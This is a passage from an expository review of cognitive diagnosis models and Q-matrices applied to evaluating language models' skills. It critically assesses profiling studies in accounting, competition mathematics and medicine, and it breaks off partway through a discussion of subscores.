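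G-DINA gives each combination of the required skills its own chance of success, so having one of two skills can help a little, a lot or not at all. It has more numbers to estimate than DINA, since an item that requires four skills has 16 probabilities instead of two. Analysts can also test whether DINA's assumption holds. *Applying the M2 Statistic to Evaluate the Fit of Diagnostic Classification Models* simulated skills that could compensate for each other and found that a standard measure of fit could detect that DINA was the wrong model, provided that the sample was large.

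Item response theory uses a continuous scale instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Its formula compares the test-taker's ability, θ, with the item's difficulty, β:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The item's discrimination, a, sets how quickly that chance changes with ability. If a is 1, the chance is 88% for a test-taker two units above the difficulty and 12% for one who is two units below it. This model handles difficulty better than DINA, but it measures only one ability.

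Multidimensional item response theory uses several abilities. In its usual form, each item has a weight for every ability, and the chance of success depends on the weighted sum of the abilities minus the item's difficulty. Suppose an item gives algebra and geometry a weight of 1 each. A language model with abilities of 3 in algebra and −1 in geometry then has the same chance of success as one with 1 in both, because both sums are 2. The formula lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in the other, even on an item that requires geometry.

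The abilities also have no names unless the analyst supplies them. Without a Q-matrix, an analyst can rotate the axes and adjust the weights without changing any prediction, so "Ability 1" might be mostly algebra in one analysis and a blend of algebra and reading in the next. Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEval*, trained such a model several times on the same data and found almost no correlation between the abilities from different runs, compared with 0.96 when a fixed Q-matrix tied each ability to a skill.

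### Neural cognitive diagnosis

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cognitive Diagnosis for Intelligent Education Systems*, combined the continuous scales of item response theory with the Q-matrix. Their method gives each test-taker a mastery value between 0 and 1 for every skill. It gives each item a difficulty between 0 and 1 for every skill, and one discrimination value. To predict an answer:

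1. Subtract the item's difficulty from the test-taker's mastery, skill by skill.
2. Multiply each difference by the item's entry in the Q-matrix, which sets the skills that the item doesn't require to zero.
3. Multiply the results by the item's discrimination.
4. Pass them through a small neural network, which turns them into a probability of a right answer.

The first three steps compute x = q ∘ (h − d) × a, where h is the list of mastery values, d the list of difficulties, q the item's row of the Q-matrix and a its discrimination, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose a test-taker has mastery of 0.9 in skill A and 0.2 in skill B, and an item with a discrimination of 0.5 requires only A, with a difficulty of 0.4. The network receives 0.25 for A and 0 for B. If the item also required B, with a difficulty of 0.5, the network would receive −0.15 for B.

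All these values start out random. Training adjusts them and the network's weights until the predictions match the recorded answers as closely as possible. The network can learn from the data how much a surplus in one skill makes up for a shortfall in another, whereas DINA and DINO fix this in advance.

Wang and colleagues allow no negative weights in the network, so raising a test-taker's mastery of any skill can never lower the predicted chance of success. Without this rule, training could give a higher mastery value to a student who does worse. To test the rule, they checked how often the student with the higher mastery value for a concept also did better on exercises about it. The agreement was much lower when they dropped the rule, and also when they had the network learn its own Q-matrix.

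They compared the methods on two sets of school records, one from Chinese high-school mathematics exams and one from the online tutoring system ASSISTments. The table gives the share of held-out answers that each method predicted correctly.

| | Mathematics exams | ASSISTments |
|---|---|---|
| DINA | 59.3% | 65.0% |
| Item response theory | 78.2% | 67.4% |
| Multidimensional item response theory | 79.3% | 70.1% |
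| Neural cognitive diagnosis | 79.2% | 71.9% |

The neural method predicted the exam answers no better than multidimensional item response theory did, but it has the advantage that its numbers refer to named skills. Prediction is also an indirect test of a diagnosis, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody can observe a student's true proficiency. A mastery value of 0.6 is a position on a scale produced by training, not a 60% chance that the student has the skill. It is meaningful only when compared with the item difficulties or other students' values.

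Two teams have used this method on language models. Arda and colleagues calculate a question's difficulty from its text, so they can predict answers to questions no language model has tried. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a version close to the original to estimate 35 mathematical abilities.

### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation uses only the response matrix. The analyst gives each item a short list of numbers, e, and each test-taker another, u, then adjusts the lists until the sum of their entry-by-entry products is close to the actual grade. If e = (1, 0.5) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the estimate is 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, a right answer. Streaming services use a similar method to predict which films a customer will like. Wang and colleagues object that the numbers do not correspond to any particular concept.

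In *From Scores to Skills*, Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) estimate mastery of named concepts by factorising the response matrix and the Q-matrix together. They used this method to assess 30 language models on finance. Each financial concept gets its own list of numbers, v, and the product of an item's list, e, and v must come close to the item's entry for that concept in the Q-matrix. The same e is also multiplied by a language model's list, u, to approximate the response matrix. This makes the lists for language models and concepts comparable, so the product of u and v estimates how well a language model has mastered a concept. None of the numbers can be negative.

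Kuang and colleagues say that DINA partly inspired their method, but each product is a sum, so a high value on one hidden dimension can make up for a low one on another. They report that their method matched 94% of the answers, compared with 71% for a neural method and 75% for another based on graphs. However, they compared the methods on the same answers they had used to fit the lists. A flexible method can score well on such a test by memorising the answers, so the figures do not show that their method diagnoses better.

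### Three ways to build a Q-matrix

Errors in the Q-matrix distort everything estimated from it. If the matrix omits a skill that an item requires, test-takers who lack that skill fail unexpectedly, and DINA treats their failures as slips. If it lists an unnecessary skill, DINA treats correct answers from test-takers without that skill as lucky guesses. *Applying GenAI to Optimize Q-Matrix Construction for Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment* explains that such errors can then put test-takers in the wrong profile. The slip of nearly one half on the MATH problems may be partly due to skills missing from the matrix.

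Kuang and colleagues took 70 concepts from the outline of China's exam for certified accountants. Three people with training in finance (an undergraduate, a master's student and an associate professor) each wrote one question per concept, giving 210 questions. The other two then checked each question and independently labelled its concepts. Agreement was very high, at 0.937 out of 1. High agreement is easier to reach when each question is written with a single concept in mind.

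Labelling someone else's questions is harder. *The Use of AI Tools to Develop and Validate Q-Matrices* (Fan, Bialo and Li, 2026) used a 20-item reading test that already had a Q-matrix. Earlier researchers had built the matrix from students' spoken accounts of their thinking and expert judgement, then validated it against students' answers. Four advanced doctoral students with long experience of teaching English had also labelled the items after a training session. All four scored below 0.63 for agreement with the validated matrix on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Gierl and colleagues quote Tatsuoka's warning that experts who solve the problems by different methods could produce entirely different matrices. A language model may solve them by a method that no expert considered.

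**Language models that label items.** Fan and colleagues gave several AI systems the same training materials as the doctoral students. They ran the test in May 2025 and again with newer versions in January 2026. The table gives each system's agreement with the validated matrix.

| May 2025 | Kappa | January 2026 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.42 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.33 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.26 |
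| DeepSeek V3 | 0.26 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.21 |
| ChatGPT 4.5 | 0.24 | ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.16 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the validated matrix more closely than any of the four people did, but all the newer versions matched it less closely than any of the people. Fan and colleagues note that results can vary from run to run, so part of the decline may be chance. Another part clearly arose because ChatGPT 5.2 listed neither vocabulary nor syntax for any item, on the grounds that none depended on rare words or complicated sentences. The validated matrix lists one or both for 13 of the 20 items.

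Which skills belong in a Q-matrix depends on who takes the test. ChatGPT's choice was wrong for people learning English, but it might suit a test for language models, which seldom fail a question because they don't know an ordinary word. Fan and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which ChatGPT-4o came close to the experts' matrix for 12 items on subtracting fractions. Those items are much simpler, and researchers have analysed the classic fraction data so often that ChatGPT's training text may have included a published matrix.

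Experts would have to label thousands of items in language-model benchmarks, so evaluators have mostly used AI instead. Arda and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to list the skills needed for each of 9,523 items. It produced 13,276 different phrases, which they grouped by meaning into 100 skills. Three engineers then checked 780 sampled item-skill pairs and accepted 83.6% by majority vote. They judged only whether the listed skills were necessary, so the check could not reveal missing ones. The grouping also removed detail, reducing the average number of skills per item from 2.9 to 1.5.

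Zhang, Gong and colleagues involved experts more closely. A language model proposed the abilities and organised them into a hierarchy, which experts reviewed in full. A language model then labelled the items, and the experts checked a random 10%. When they found a systematic error, they corrected it throughout the data.

**Text embeddings revised using the answers.** An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Liu and colleagues computed an embedding for each MATH problem together with its solution, then grouped the problems into 28 clusters of at least ten problems each. Gemini 3 Pro summarised the skill that the problems in each cluster seemed to share. The resulting draft of the Q-matrix listed only the cluster's skill for each problem.

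The draft serves as a prior, a starting belief that evidence can change. Liu and colleagues gave each entry a 90% chance of being right, or odds of 9 to 1. The answers outweigh this prior if they are more than nine times as probable with the entry reversed. With 2,765 language models, a small difference per answer is enough. If reversing an entry makes each model's answer 0.1% more probable on average, the answers together become about 16 times as probable (1.001 to the power 2,765).

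Liu and colleagues describe three problems whose skill labels were re-estimated from the answers. A problem about powers of the imaginary unit i kept its label, complex numbers. A problem about the shortest distance from a point to a curve kept its label, "range of functions", and gained "solve equations", which the solution does involve. The third problem asks for every possible value of a + b if the equations x² + ax + b = 0 and ax² + bx + 1 = 0 have a root in common. Its label, complex numbers, was replaced with solving equations and the range of functions. Liu and colleagues defend this change by saying that the solution needs no explicit calculation with complex numbers. But one of the two possible values, 2, arises only when the shared root is not a real number, so a solver who ignores complex roots will miss it. The revised matrix may therefore describe this problem less accurately,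 even if it predicts the answers better.

*Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* argues that even an expert's matrix is a specification that may be wrong, so analysts should check both how closely a new matrix matches the experts' matrix and how well it fits the answers. The example of the shared root shows that good fit alone is not enough.

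### Too many profiles

Each extra skill doubles the number of possible profiles, so K skills give 2^K profiles. Ten skills give 1,024, the 28 skills in the MATH analysis give more than 268 million, and the 70 financial concepts give about 10²¹. The standard way to fit DINA adds up the probability of each test-taker's answers over every profile, as in the tables above, but this is impossible with so many profiles.

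Prerequisites among skills can reduce the number of possible skill profiles. Gierl and colleagues give an example with four skills, in which the first is necessary for the second and fourth, and the second is necessary for the third. Only 6 of the 15 profiles with at least one mastered skill are then possible. This helps only if the same prerequisites hold for language models.

Liu and colleagues avoid the long sum by working on one skill at a time:

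1. For each language model and each skill, work out how much more probable its answers are with the skill than without it, given the current estimates of everything else. Then draw "has it" or "lacks it" at random with the corresponding odds.
2. Do the same for every entry in the Q-matrix, including the prior odds.
3. For each item, re-estimate c as the share of right answers among language models that have all the required skills, and g as the share among the rest.
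4. Repeat, averaging over the rounds so that the estimates settle down.

The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of skills instead of doubling with each added skill. In simulations with 3,000 test-takers, 2,000 items and 30 skills, estimation took about seven minutes.

In the simulations, noise also made it harder to get every skill in a long profile right. With 30 skills, 1,000 items, c = 0.7 and g = 0.3, the method classified 98% of individual skills correctly but got every skill right for only about 61% of test-takers. Tripling the number of test-takers from 1,000 to 3,000 hardly helped. Doubling the number of items raised the 61% to 94%, and using less noisy items (c = 0.8, g = 0.2) raised it to 98% with the original 1,000 items. The MATH data had 28 skills, 903 items and about as much noise as the simulation with c = 0.7 and g = 0.3. The simulated answers also followed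 DINA exactly, which real answers are unlikely to do.

### When the answers fit several diagnoses

Some tests cannot settle a diagnosis however many people take them. A model is identifiable if different values of its unknowns always predict different patterns of answers. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, proved that DINA's slips, guesses and profile shares are identifiable exactly when the Q-matrix meets three conditions:

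- The Q-matrix is complete, with a single-skill item for every skill.
- At least three items require each skill.
- After setting aside one single-skill item for each skill, no two skills have the same column of zeros and ones in what remains.

The three-item test above does not meet all three conditions, because only two items require each skill. Three items have eight possible patterns of answers, whose frequencies must add up to 1, so the data provide only seven independent numbers for estimating DINA's nine unknowns: three slips, three guesses and three independent profile shares. The worked example gave an answer only because it assumed the values of c and g and the starting probabilities. Adding one more item for A alone and another for B alone would meet all three conditions.

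Gu and Xu also describe a ten-item test that fails the third condition, though it looks adequate. Item 1 requires A, item 2 requires B, and the other eight require both. Every slip and guess probability is 0.2. Solving their equations for this test gives the two alternatives in the table, which predict exactly the same frequency for every pattern of answers as the true values do.

| | True values | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
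|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 10% | 8.8% | 9.8% |
| A only | 30% | 21.2% | 42.5% |
| B only | 40% | 50% | 27.7% |
| Both skills | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Guess on item 1 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Guess on item 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.34 |

An evaluator could not tell from the answers whether more test-takers have only A or only B. Gu and Xu stress that this problem comes from the design of the test, so a larger sample does not fix it. Responses from thousands of language models have no advantage here over responses from a few hundred pupils.

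The validated reading matrix that Fan and colleagues used fails the first of these conditions. No item requires only inference, and all three inference items also require vocabulary, so under DINA the test can't measure inference in a reader with a poor vocabulary. In *Theorems and Methods of a Complete Q Matrix With Attribute Hierarchies*, Cai, Tu and Ding (2018) simulated tests of skills that build on one another and found that leaving out just one necessary type of item sharply reduced accuracy for the skill concerned.

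To learn the Q-matrix from the answers as well, an evaluator using DINA needs at least K + log₂K + 1 items, where K is the number of skills and the logarithm is rounded up, according to *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018). For 28 skills that is 34 items, and most benchmarks have many times that number. The requirement for single-skill items is harder to meet, because a hard problem seldom depends on only one skill.

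### Retrofitting

Retrofitting means fitting a cognitive diagnosis model to a test that was not designed for diagnosis. Analysts choose the skills after the test exists and can use only its existing items. Coates (2026) reports in *Are attributes in "true" diagnostic classification modelling studies theoretically distinct* that retrofitting studies outnumber those with purpose-built tests, even though educational researchers have criticised retrofitting for years.

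The makers of many ordinary tests choose items to measure a single overall ability, so the answers may contain little information about separate skills. *Beyond retrofitting* lists flat mastery profiles among the common results, meaning that a test-taker appears to have nearly all the skills or nearly none. A teacher learns little more from a flat profile than from the total score. A fixed set of items may also include only a few for some skills, and two skills may always occur together. Analysts then merge such skills into compound ones, such as "measure, estimate, and understand properties of lines and angles". Coates adds that retrofitted models often fit the answers poorly, that their skills may not help teachers understand how pupils think, and that analysts rarely do enough to validate them.

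Gierl and colleagues recommended naming the skills before writing any items. *Cognitive diagnostic modelling in healthcare professions education* likewise advises against building a Q-matrix for old items. Defenders of retrofitting accept most of the criticisms but argue that imperfect feedback is better than none. Retrofitting does sometimes work. For example, *The accuracy and consistency of mastery for each content domain* found that DINA acceptably fitted the answers to a medical licensing exam that was not designed for diagnosis.

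Critics particularly object to yes-or-no verdicts on very broad skills. Such a verdict makes sense for "convert a whole number to a fraction" but less for "algebra", since a pupil can know half of algebra. Coates replies that the two differ only in degree, because even converting a whole number involves choosing a denominator and then multiplying. Coates's criterion is whether the parts hold together reliably enough to work as one skill. Coates still concludes that models with broad skills may suit only a narrow range of tests.

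Most cognitive diagnosis of language models is retrofitted to existing tests. The MATH problems came from mathematics competitions, and none of the benchmarks that Arda and colleagues or Zhang, Gong and colleagues used was built around their lists of skills. The 210 accounting questions by Kuang and colleagues are an exception. Zhang, Gong and colleagues found that their estimates were weak for abilities with fewer than ten items, but an evaluator who has too few items for a skill can at least write more and test the same language models again.

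Removing test items can also hide the gaps that a diagnosis is meant to find. Coates warns against dropping items only because they fit the statistical model badly, since the list of skills may be at fault. Liu and colleagues cut a test from 1,324 problems to 903 by removing those that fewer than 5% of the language models solved, because these carried too little information for stable estimates. If almost every language model failed the problems requiring a particular skill, those problems were removed and the skill could not appear in any profile.

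## What skill profiles of language models have found

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 used such methods to profile the skills of language models, one in accounting, two in mathematics and one in medicine. Each team argues that a total score hides differences between models. Whether the profiles support this claim depends on how many questions cover each skill and how well a model has to do to count as having mastered it.

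### Accounting

Kuang and colleagues tested 30 models on their 210 questions, three for each of 70 concepts. Thirteen were closed models such as GPT-4, available only through the developer's service, fifteen were open models, which anyone can download, and two specialised in finance. The questions were in Chinese, and the researchers instructed the models to return only the letter of the answer. They cut responses off after 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left little room to write out a calculation. They collected ten responses to each question and averaged the grades.

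A model counted as having mastered a concept if its estimated probability of mastery was above 0.9. The table shows some of the results.

| | Questions right | Concepts mastered (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-Pro-256k | 84% | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 39 |
| GLM-4 | 63% | 40 |
| Grok 3 | 63% | 27 |
| GPT-4 | 63% | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 | 57% | 11 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 34% | 17 |

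GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had the same score as GPT-4 but mastered 15 more concepts. It also mastered more concepts than ByteDance's Doubao, which scored 21 points higher.

Doubao and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same score and mastered almost the same number of concepts, but the sets of concepts differ. Gemini did better on leases and on contingencies (obligations that depend on an uncertain event). Doubao did better on long-term investment, long-term financing and working capital. Kuang and colleagues conclude that the two models specialise in different parts of the field.

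With three questions per concept, chance alone could produce a contrast like this. Suppose that two models each have an 84% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the concept. Each will get all three questions right on about 59% of the concepts (0.84³), or 41 of the 70. On about 34 concepts, only one of the models will get all three right. The models would appear to specialize in different concepts, although neither is stronger on some concepts than on others. Real models tend to miss the same hard questions, which would reduce the number of chance differences but not remove them.

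The result for a single concept is just as uncertain. A model with a 37% chance of answering each question correctly will get all three right one time in twenty, and a model with a 63% chance will get all three wrong equally often. With ten questions, a model would need a 74% chance on each to get a perfect score that often. Three questions are enough to identify concepts worth testing with more questions. Grouped by subject, the questions could also support broader comparisons, since the accountancy exam has six subjects and the test averages 35 questions on each.

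The factorisation that Kuang and colleagues used also draws on answers about other concepts, so its estimates don't depend on three answers alone. But this makes the count of mastered concepts hard to interpret, as a second test shows. The researchers labelled 101 accounting-related questions from FinEval, an older Chinese finance benchmark, with the same concepts. Doubao-1.5-Pro-256k got 85% of these questions right but mastered only 6 of the 38 concepts they covered. DBRX, an open model from the American company Databricks, got 42% right and mastered 7. Doubao's score amounts to about 15 wrong answers, which seem too few to prevent mastery of 32 concepts. They might be enough if the errors were spread thinly over the ten runs and a single wrong answer could lower a concept's estimate below 0.9. In that case the count would depend more on consistency than on knowledge.

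Kuang and colleagues also used the labels to look for gaps in FinEval. The 101 questions they labelled left out 32 of the 70 concepts, while 13 questions concerned commercial law. This imbalance can distort a total score. Gemini 1.5 mastered 13 concepts, as many as any model did, but scored only 66%, which the researchers attribute to its weakness on frequently tested concepts such as commercial law. They say that existing benchmarks rarely test deferred tax liabilities, the classification of leases or regulatory ratios. But they labelled only about one in twenty of FinEval's more than 2,000 questions, so the rest may cover some of the missing concepts.

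To validate the diagnoses, the researchers looked at two concepts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not mastered. Claude had answered all six questions on them wrong. Five auditing experts, who did not know the original labels, named the main concept behind each question, and 28 of their 30 labels matched the originals. This agreement is good evidence that the six questions test the right concepts. It doesn't test the statistical method, since anyone could have found the two gaps by counting wrong answers. The researchers also didn't write new questions on the two concepts to see if Claude would fail those too.

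Some low scores may have little to do with accounting. Falcon-7B got 10% right and mastered none of the skills, but guessing would earn 25% on questions with four options. Kuang and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of Chinese text in Falcon's training. The model may have failed to follow the instructions, in which case the profile doesn't measure its knowledge of accounting. The paper's introduction also pairs models with similar profiles, GPT-3.5 with DeepSeek-VL and FinGPT with FinQwen, but none of these four appears in the paper's list of tested models or in its results.

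### Competition mathematics

Liu and colleagues had many more questions per skill, with 903 MATH problems for 28 skills. The 2,765 models they studied came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on the website Hugging Face.

"Mastery" means much less here than in a classroom, where a pupil who failed half of the fractions items would not normally count as having mastered fractions. The average c was 0.53, so a model classed as having every skill a problem requires still failed it almost half the time. In this study, a model counts as having the required skills if it belongs to the more successful of two groups, and the dividing line depends on which other models are in the data.

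The averages of c and g (0.53 and 0.15) also allow a rough estimate of how often the answers don't match the classification. The models solved 26% of the problems overall. If x is the share of answers that came from models with every required skill, then 0.53x + 0.15(1 − x) = 0.26, so x is about 0.29. Out of every 100 answers, then, about 29 came from models with all the skills, and about 15 of these were right. The other 71 came from models that supposedly lacked a skill, and about 11 of these were right, which is roughly two in five of all correct answers. These are unlikely to be lucky guesses, because MATH problems have no answer options. The models may have had part of the skill, used another method or remembered the solution.

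The estimated probability of mastery, averaged over all the models, ranged from 0.31 for congruences (arithmetic with remainders) to 0.50 for integer constraints and common divisors. Liu and colleagues conclude that models are better at rule-based algebra and worse at geometry and counting. Their figures only partly fit this conclusion, since "solve equations" is among the weakest skills at 0.39 and "triangle inequality" is among the strongest at 0.49.

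The difficulty arises partly because the answers changed which skills the Q-matrix lists for each problem, sometimes for the worse. One problem asks for the values of k that give three linear equations a nonzero solution. The solver sets a determinant to zero, which leads to k³ − k = 0. The draft Q-matrix listed one skill, "matrix determinant and trigonometry". The answers added six more, including polynomials and their roots, which the solution does use, but also "game theory with integers" and "word problem with percentage". Liu and colleagues call some of the additions noise. Under DINA, a model is now expected to solve the problem only if it has all seven skills, so its answer counts as evidence about its skill with percentages.

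Other revisions were improvements. A problem about the areas of a hundred concentric circles was labeled only "triangle inequality", and the revision based on the answers added "circles and angles". It kept the original label, though, so the problem is still listed as requiring the triangle inequality, which it doesn't involve.

Many of the 2,765 models are fine-tuned (further trained) versions of the same base models. Models with a common origin tend to make the same mistakes, but DINA treats them as independent test-takers, so their answers appear to be stronger evidence for changing a label than they are.

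### Did newer Llama models get worse?

Liu and colleagues also averaged the profiles of models with the same base. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen were strong on nearly all skills, scoring about 0.55 to 0.75. DeepSeek versions were uneven, scoring 0.58 on common divisors but 0.20 on vectors. Most other families scored between 0.25 and 0.45 on most skills. Newer generations usually did better than older ones, except that versions of Meta's LLaMA-2, released in 2023, outscored versions of its successors.

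| Base model | Average share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 28.5% |
| LLaMA-3 | 12.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 15.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 11.9% |

These figures describe the models people uploaded, not Meta's own releases. Liu and colleagues also removed every model that solved fewer than 5% of the problems. This and the removal of very hard problems cut the number of models from 4,491 to 2,765. The 5% rule could produce the reversal by itself. For example, if nine of ten LLaMA-2 versions solved 2% of the problems and the tenth, heavily trained on mathematics, solved 28%, the rule would remove the nine and raise the LLaMA-2 average from 4.6% to 28%. If ten LLaMA-3 versions all solved 12%, they would all stay, and LLaMA-2 would look more than twice as good as LLaMA-3 despite having the lower average before the removal.

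The sample is therefore a more likely explanation than a real decline in ability. The paper doesn't give the number of LLaMA-2 versions before and after the cut, which would help to show which explanation is right. Wrong base-model entries in the leaderboard's records, which Liu and colleagues used, could also have contributed. In the accounting study, which used Meta's own models, Llama 3.1 scored 57% and Llama 2 scored 45%, but that version of Llama 3.1 was almost six times as large.

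### Predicting answers to new questions

A profile should predict how a model will do on questions it hasn't answered. Zhang, Gong and colleagues tested this with 41 models. The 35 open models had at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The test used the 748 multiple-choice mathematics questions in MMLU, the 1,351 in MMLU-Pro, and 500 open-answer problems from MATH. The Q-matrix lists 35 abilities, of which 22 are areas of knowledge, such as polynomials or probability, and 13 are types of thinking, such as error diagnosis.

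The researchers hid a random tenth of each benchmark, estimated the models' abilities from the rest, and predicted which of the hidden questions each model would answer correctly. They repeated this ten times with different random splits. They scored the predictions by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the method gave a higher probability of a correct answer to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

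Suppose the method predicts 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for three questions that the model got right, and 0.6 and 0.2 for two that it got wrong. These make six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher prediction in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

Averaged over the ten splits, each model's AUC was between 0.80 and 0.89. When the researchers estimated abilities from one benchmark and predicted answers on another, it was between 0.77 and 0.86. With new lists of abilities for each subject, the AUC was 0.79 for physics, 0.77 for chemistry and 0.78 for computer science.

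Zhang, Gong and colleagues compare these results with an AUC of 0.50 for a method that uses only the model's total score. That method could not have scored higher, because it gives every question the same probability and so all pairs of questions are tied. The comparison shows that the ability labels help to tell easy questions from hard ones, but it does not show that a model's individual profile helps. If questions labelled "integral calculus" are hard for every model, a method could predict well without knowing anything about the model being tested. A stronger baseline would predict each answer from how other models did on questions with the same labels.

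The method's success is harder to explain because of how it handles new questions. It has no information about a new question except its labels, so it sets the difficulty to 0.5 for every ability. A model with a mastery of 0.8 then has a surplus of 0.3 on each required ability. Since a surplus can never lower the predicted chance of success, the method predicts that this model will do at least as well on a question that requires four such abilities as on one that requires only one of them. Normally, one would expect it to do worse on the question that requires four. The paper doesn't examine which labels account for the good predictions.

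In one of two further checks, Zhang, Gong and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the models' estimated levels of each ability and their accuracy on the questions labeled with it. Rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the models in the same order. It exceeded 0.7 in at least two benchmarks for 18 of the 35 abilities, and in all three for 9. This is a weak test because the estimates came from the same answers, so a high correlation mainly shows that the method has reproduced its data. Low correlations are more informative, and they occurred mostly for abilities with fewer than ten questions.

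Comparing benchmarks is a better check because it uses separate sets of answers. Only 19 abilities had more than ten questions in all three benchmarks. For 14 of them, the correlation between the estimates was above 0.5 for every pair of benchmarks, and the median over all comparisons was 0.66. The estimates are therefore not just noise, but the models range from half a billion parameters to GPT-5.1, and almost any two mathematics tests would put such a mixed group in a similar order. To show that "geometry" is a separate ability, the geometry estimates from two benchmarks would have to agree more closely with each other than with the algebra estimates.

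Some of the labels are odd. "Synthesis and evaluation" applies to 62% of the 2,599 questions. No question is labeled "procedure execution", defined as carrying out computational steps accurately, although most of mathematics involves it. The method therefore has no basis for estimating this ability, yet every profile includes it among its 35 abilities. The list for computer science includes "communication and collaboration", defined partly as working effectively in a team, which a multiple-choice exam can't measure.

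### Medicine

*Fine-grained evaluation of large language models in medicine* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided two of these problems. Its 2,809 multiple-choice questions came from an unpublished Chinese test bank for students who had finished their fourth year, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training. Medical experts labelled each question with one to three of 22 fields. The team tested 41 open and closed models once on each question.

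Their statistical method picks the mastery profile whose expected answers are closest to the model's real answers, without estimating slips and guesses. For example, if three items require skill A, skill B and both skills, and a model gets only the first right, the method picks "A only". Someone with only skill A should produce exactly these answers, while the profile with neither skill leaves one mismatch and the other two profiles leave two each. The version that Zheng and colleagues used allows for skills that partly make up for each other, and gives more weight to items that nearly every model passes or nearly every model fails. A mismatch on an item that 98% of models pass counts about 13 times as much as one on an item that half of them pass.

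OpenAI's o1 had the highest score, with 2,548 right answers (91%). It mastered 20 of the 22 fields, but so did 34 other models. Every model mastered the same 15 fields, including cardiology and oncology. No model mastered liver disorders, or the field that combines electrocardiograms (ECGs), hypertension and blood lipids. Only five fields separated the models at all:

| Field | Questions | Models with mastery (of 41) |
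|---|---|---|
| Pharmacology | 6 | 40 |
| Neuroscience | 3 | 40 |
| Anaesthetics and intensive care | 21 | 39 |
| Emergency medicine | 52 | 39 |
| Radiology | 3 | 36 |

Radiology varied most, but the verdict depends on three questions, none of which includes an image.

The threshold for mastery seems to be very low. Even Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, mastered at least 17 fields. MedGemma-27B, Google's medical model, answered 67% of the questions correctly and is not among the six models that the paper lists as mastering fewer than 20 fields. By that count it has the same profile as o1, which answered 658 more questions correctly, so a hospital choosing between the two would learn more from their total scores.

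To illustrate the value of profiles, Zheng and colleagues compare three models with about 1,900 right answers each. They report that GLM-4.1v-9B-Thinking mastered two of the five fields that vary, while MedGemma-27B and GLM-4-Air each mastered three. These counts conflict with their other results, because any model that mastered 20 fields must have mastered all five, and they don't list MedGemma or GLM-4-Air among the exceptions to 20. They also warn in their conclusion of serious gaps in oncology, although every model mastered that field.

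The two fields that no model mastered would matter most to a hospital, and Zheng and colleagues use them to warn against relying on a model such as DeepSeek-R1 in a liver department. They suggest that models lack training data in these fields or that the subjects are unusually complex. But it is surprising that the strongest and weakest models all failed in the same two fields, and the paper doesn't report how many of those questions the models got right. The method may have been unable to separate these fields from others. If most ECG questions are also labeled "cardiology", for instance, the answers would provide little separate information about ECGs.

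The percentage of correct answers in each field could have settled this. The 2,809 questions have 2,856 labels in total, so at least 98% have only one label, and there are few questions where cognitive diagnosis would have to separate the effects of different fields.

### Old questions, few new ones

Both mathematics studies reuse public benchmarks. MMLU dates from 2020 and MATH from 2021, and their questions and answers have been online since then, so models may have memorised some of them. The accounting and medical questions were new to the models, but Kuang and colleagues plan to publish theirs, which would let developers train on them.

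The mathematical profiles also describe mostly open models. Every model in the leaderboard data is open, as are 35 of the 41 that Zhang, Gong and colleagues tested. Their newest closed models are GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, both from late 2025. The paper counts DeepSeek-V3.2 as an online model, but DeepSeek also publishes it for download. Profiling stronger models will require harder questions, because a model that answers almost everything correctly has no visible gaps.

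Few teams have checked their profiles independently. No team wrote new questions about a gap its method had found to test whether the model failed those too. Nor did any team check whether the profiles hold when the prompt is reworded, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Arda and colleagues give an example of a successful check on a new question. They held back a puzzle about people trading books, which requires keeping track of both the order of events and who has which book. Of the models whose other answers indicated that they had mastered both skills, 74% solved it, compared with 22 to 33% of those that had mastered only one.

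## Whether a skill profile says more than a total score

A skill profile is worth producing only if it gives an evaluator information that the total score doesn't. Makers of school tests face the same problem with subscores, which are scores on one part of a test, such as the mathematics questions in a general exam. A subscore is based on fewer questions than the total, so luck affects it more, even though it sounds more informative.

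### When a subscore adds value

Haberman's 2005 ETS report, *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, compared ways of estimating a person's true subscore, including one based on the observed subscore and one based on the total score. A true subscore is the average a person would get over many equivalent versions of that part of the test. Under the criterion Haberman published in 2008, a subscore has added value only if it predicts the true subscore more accurately than the total score does.

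Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, give the example of Mary, an invented candidate for an American teaching exam. The exam has 30 questions each in reading, mathematics, social studies and science. Mary gets 12 mathematics questions right, when the average is 19.4, and 75 questions right overall, when the average is 78.6. Her true mathematics score could be either of these:

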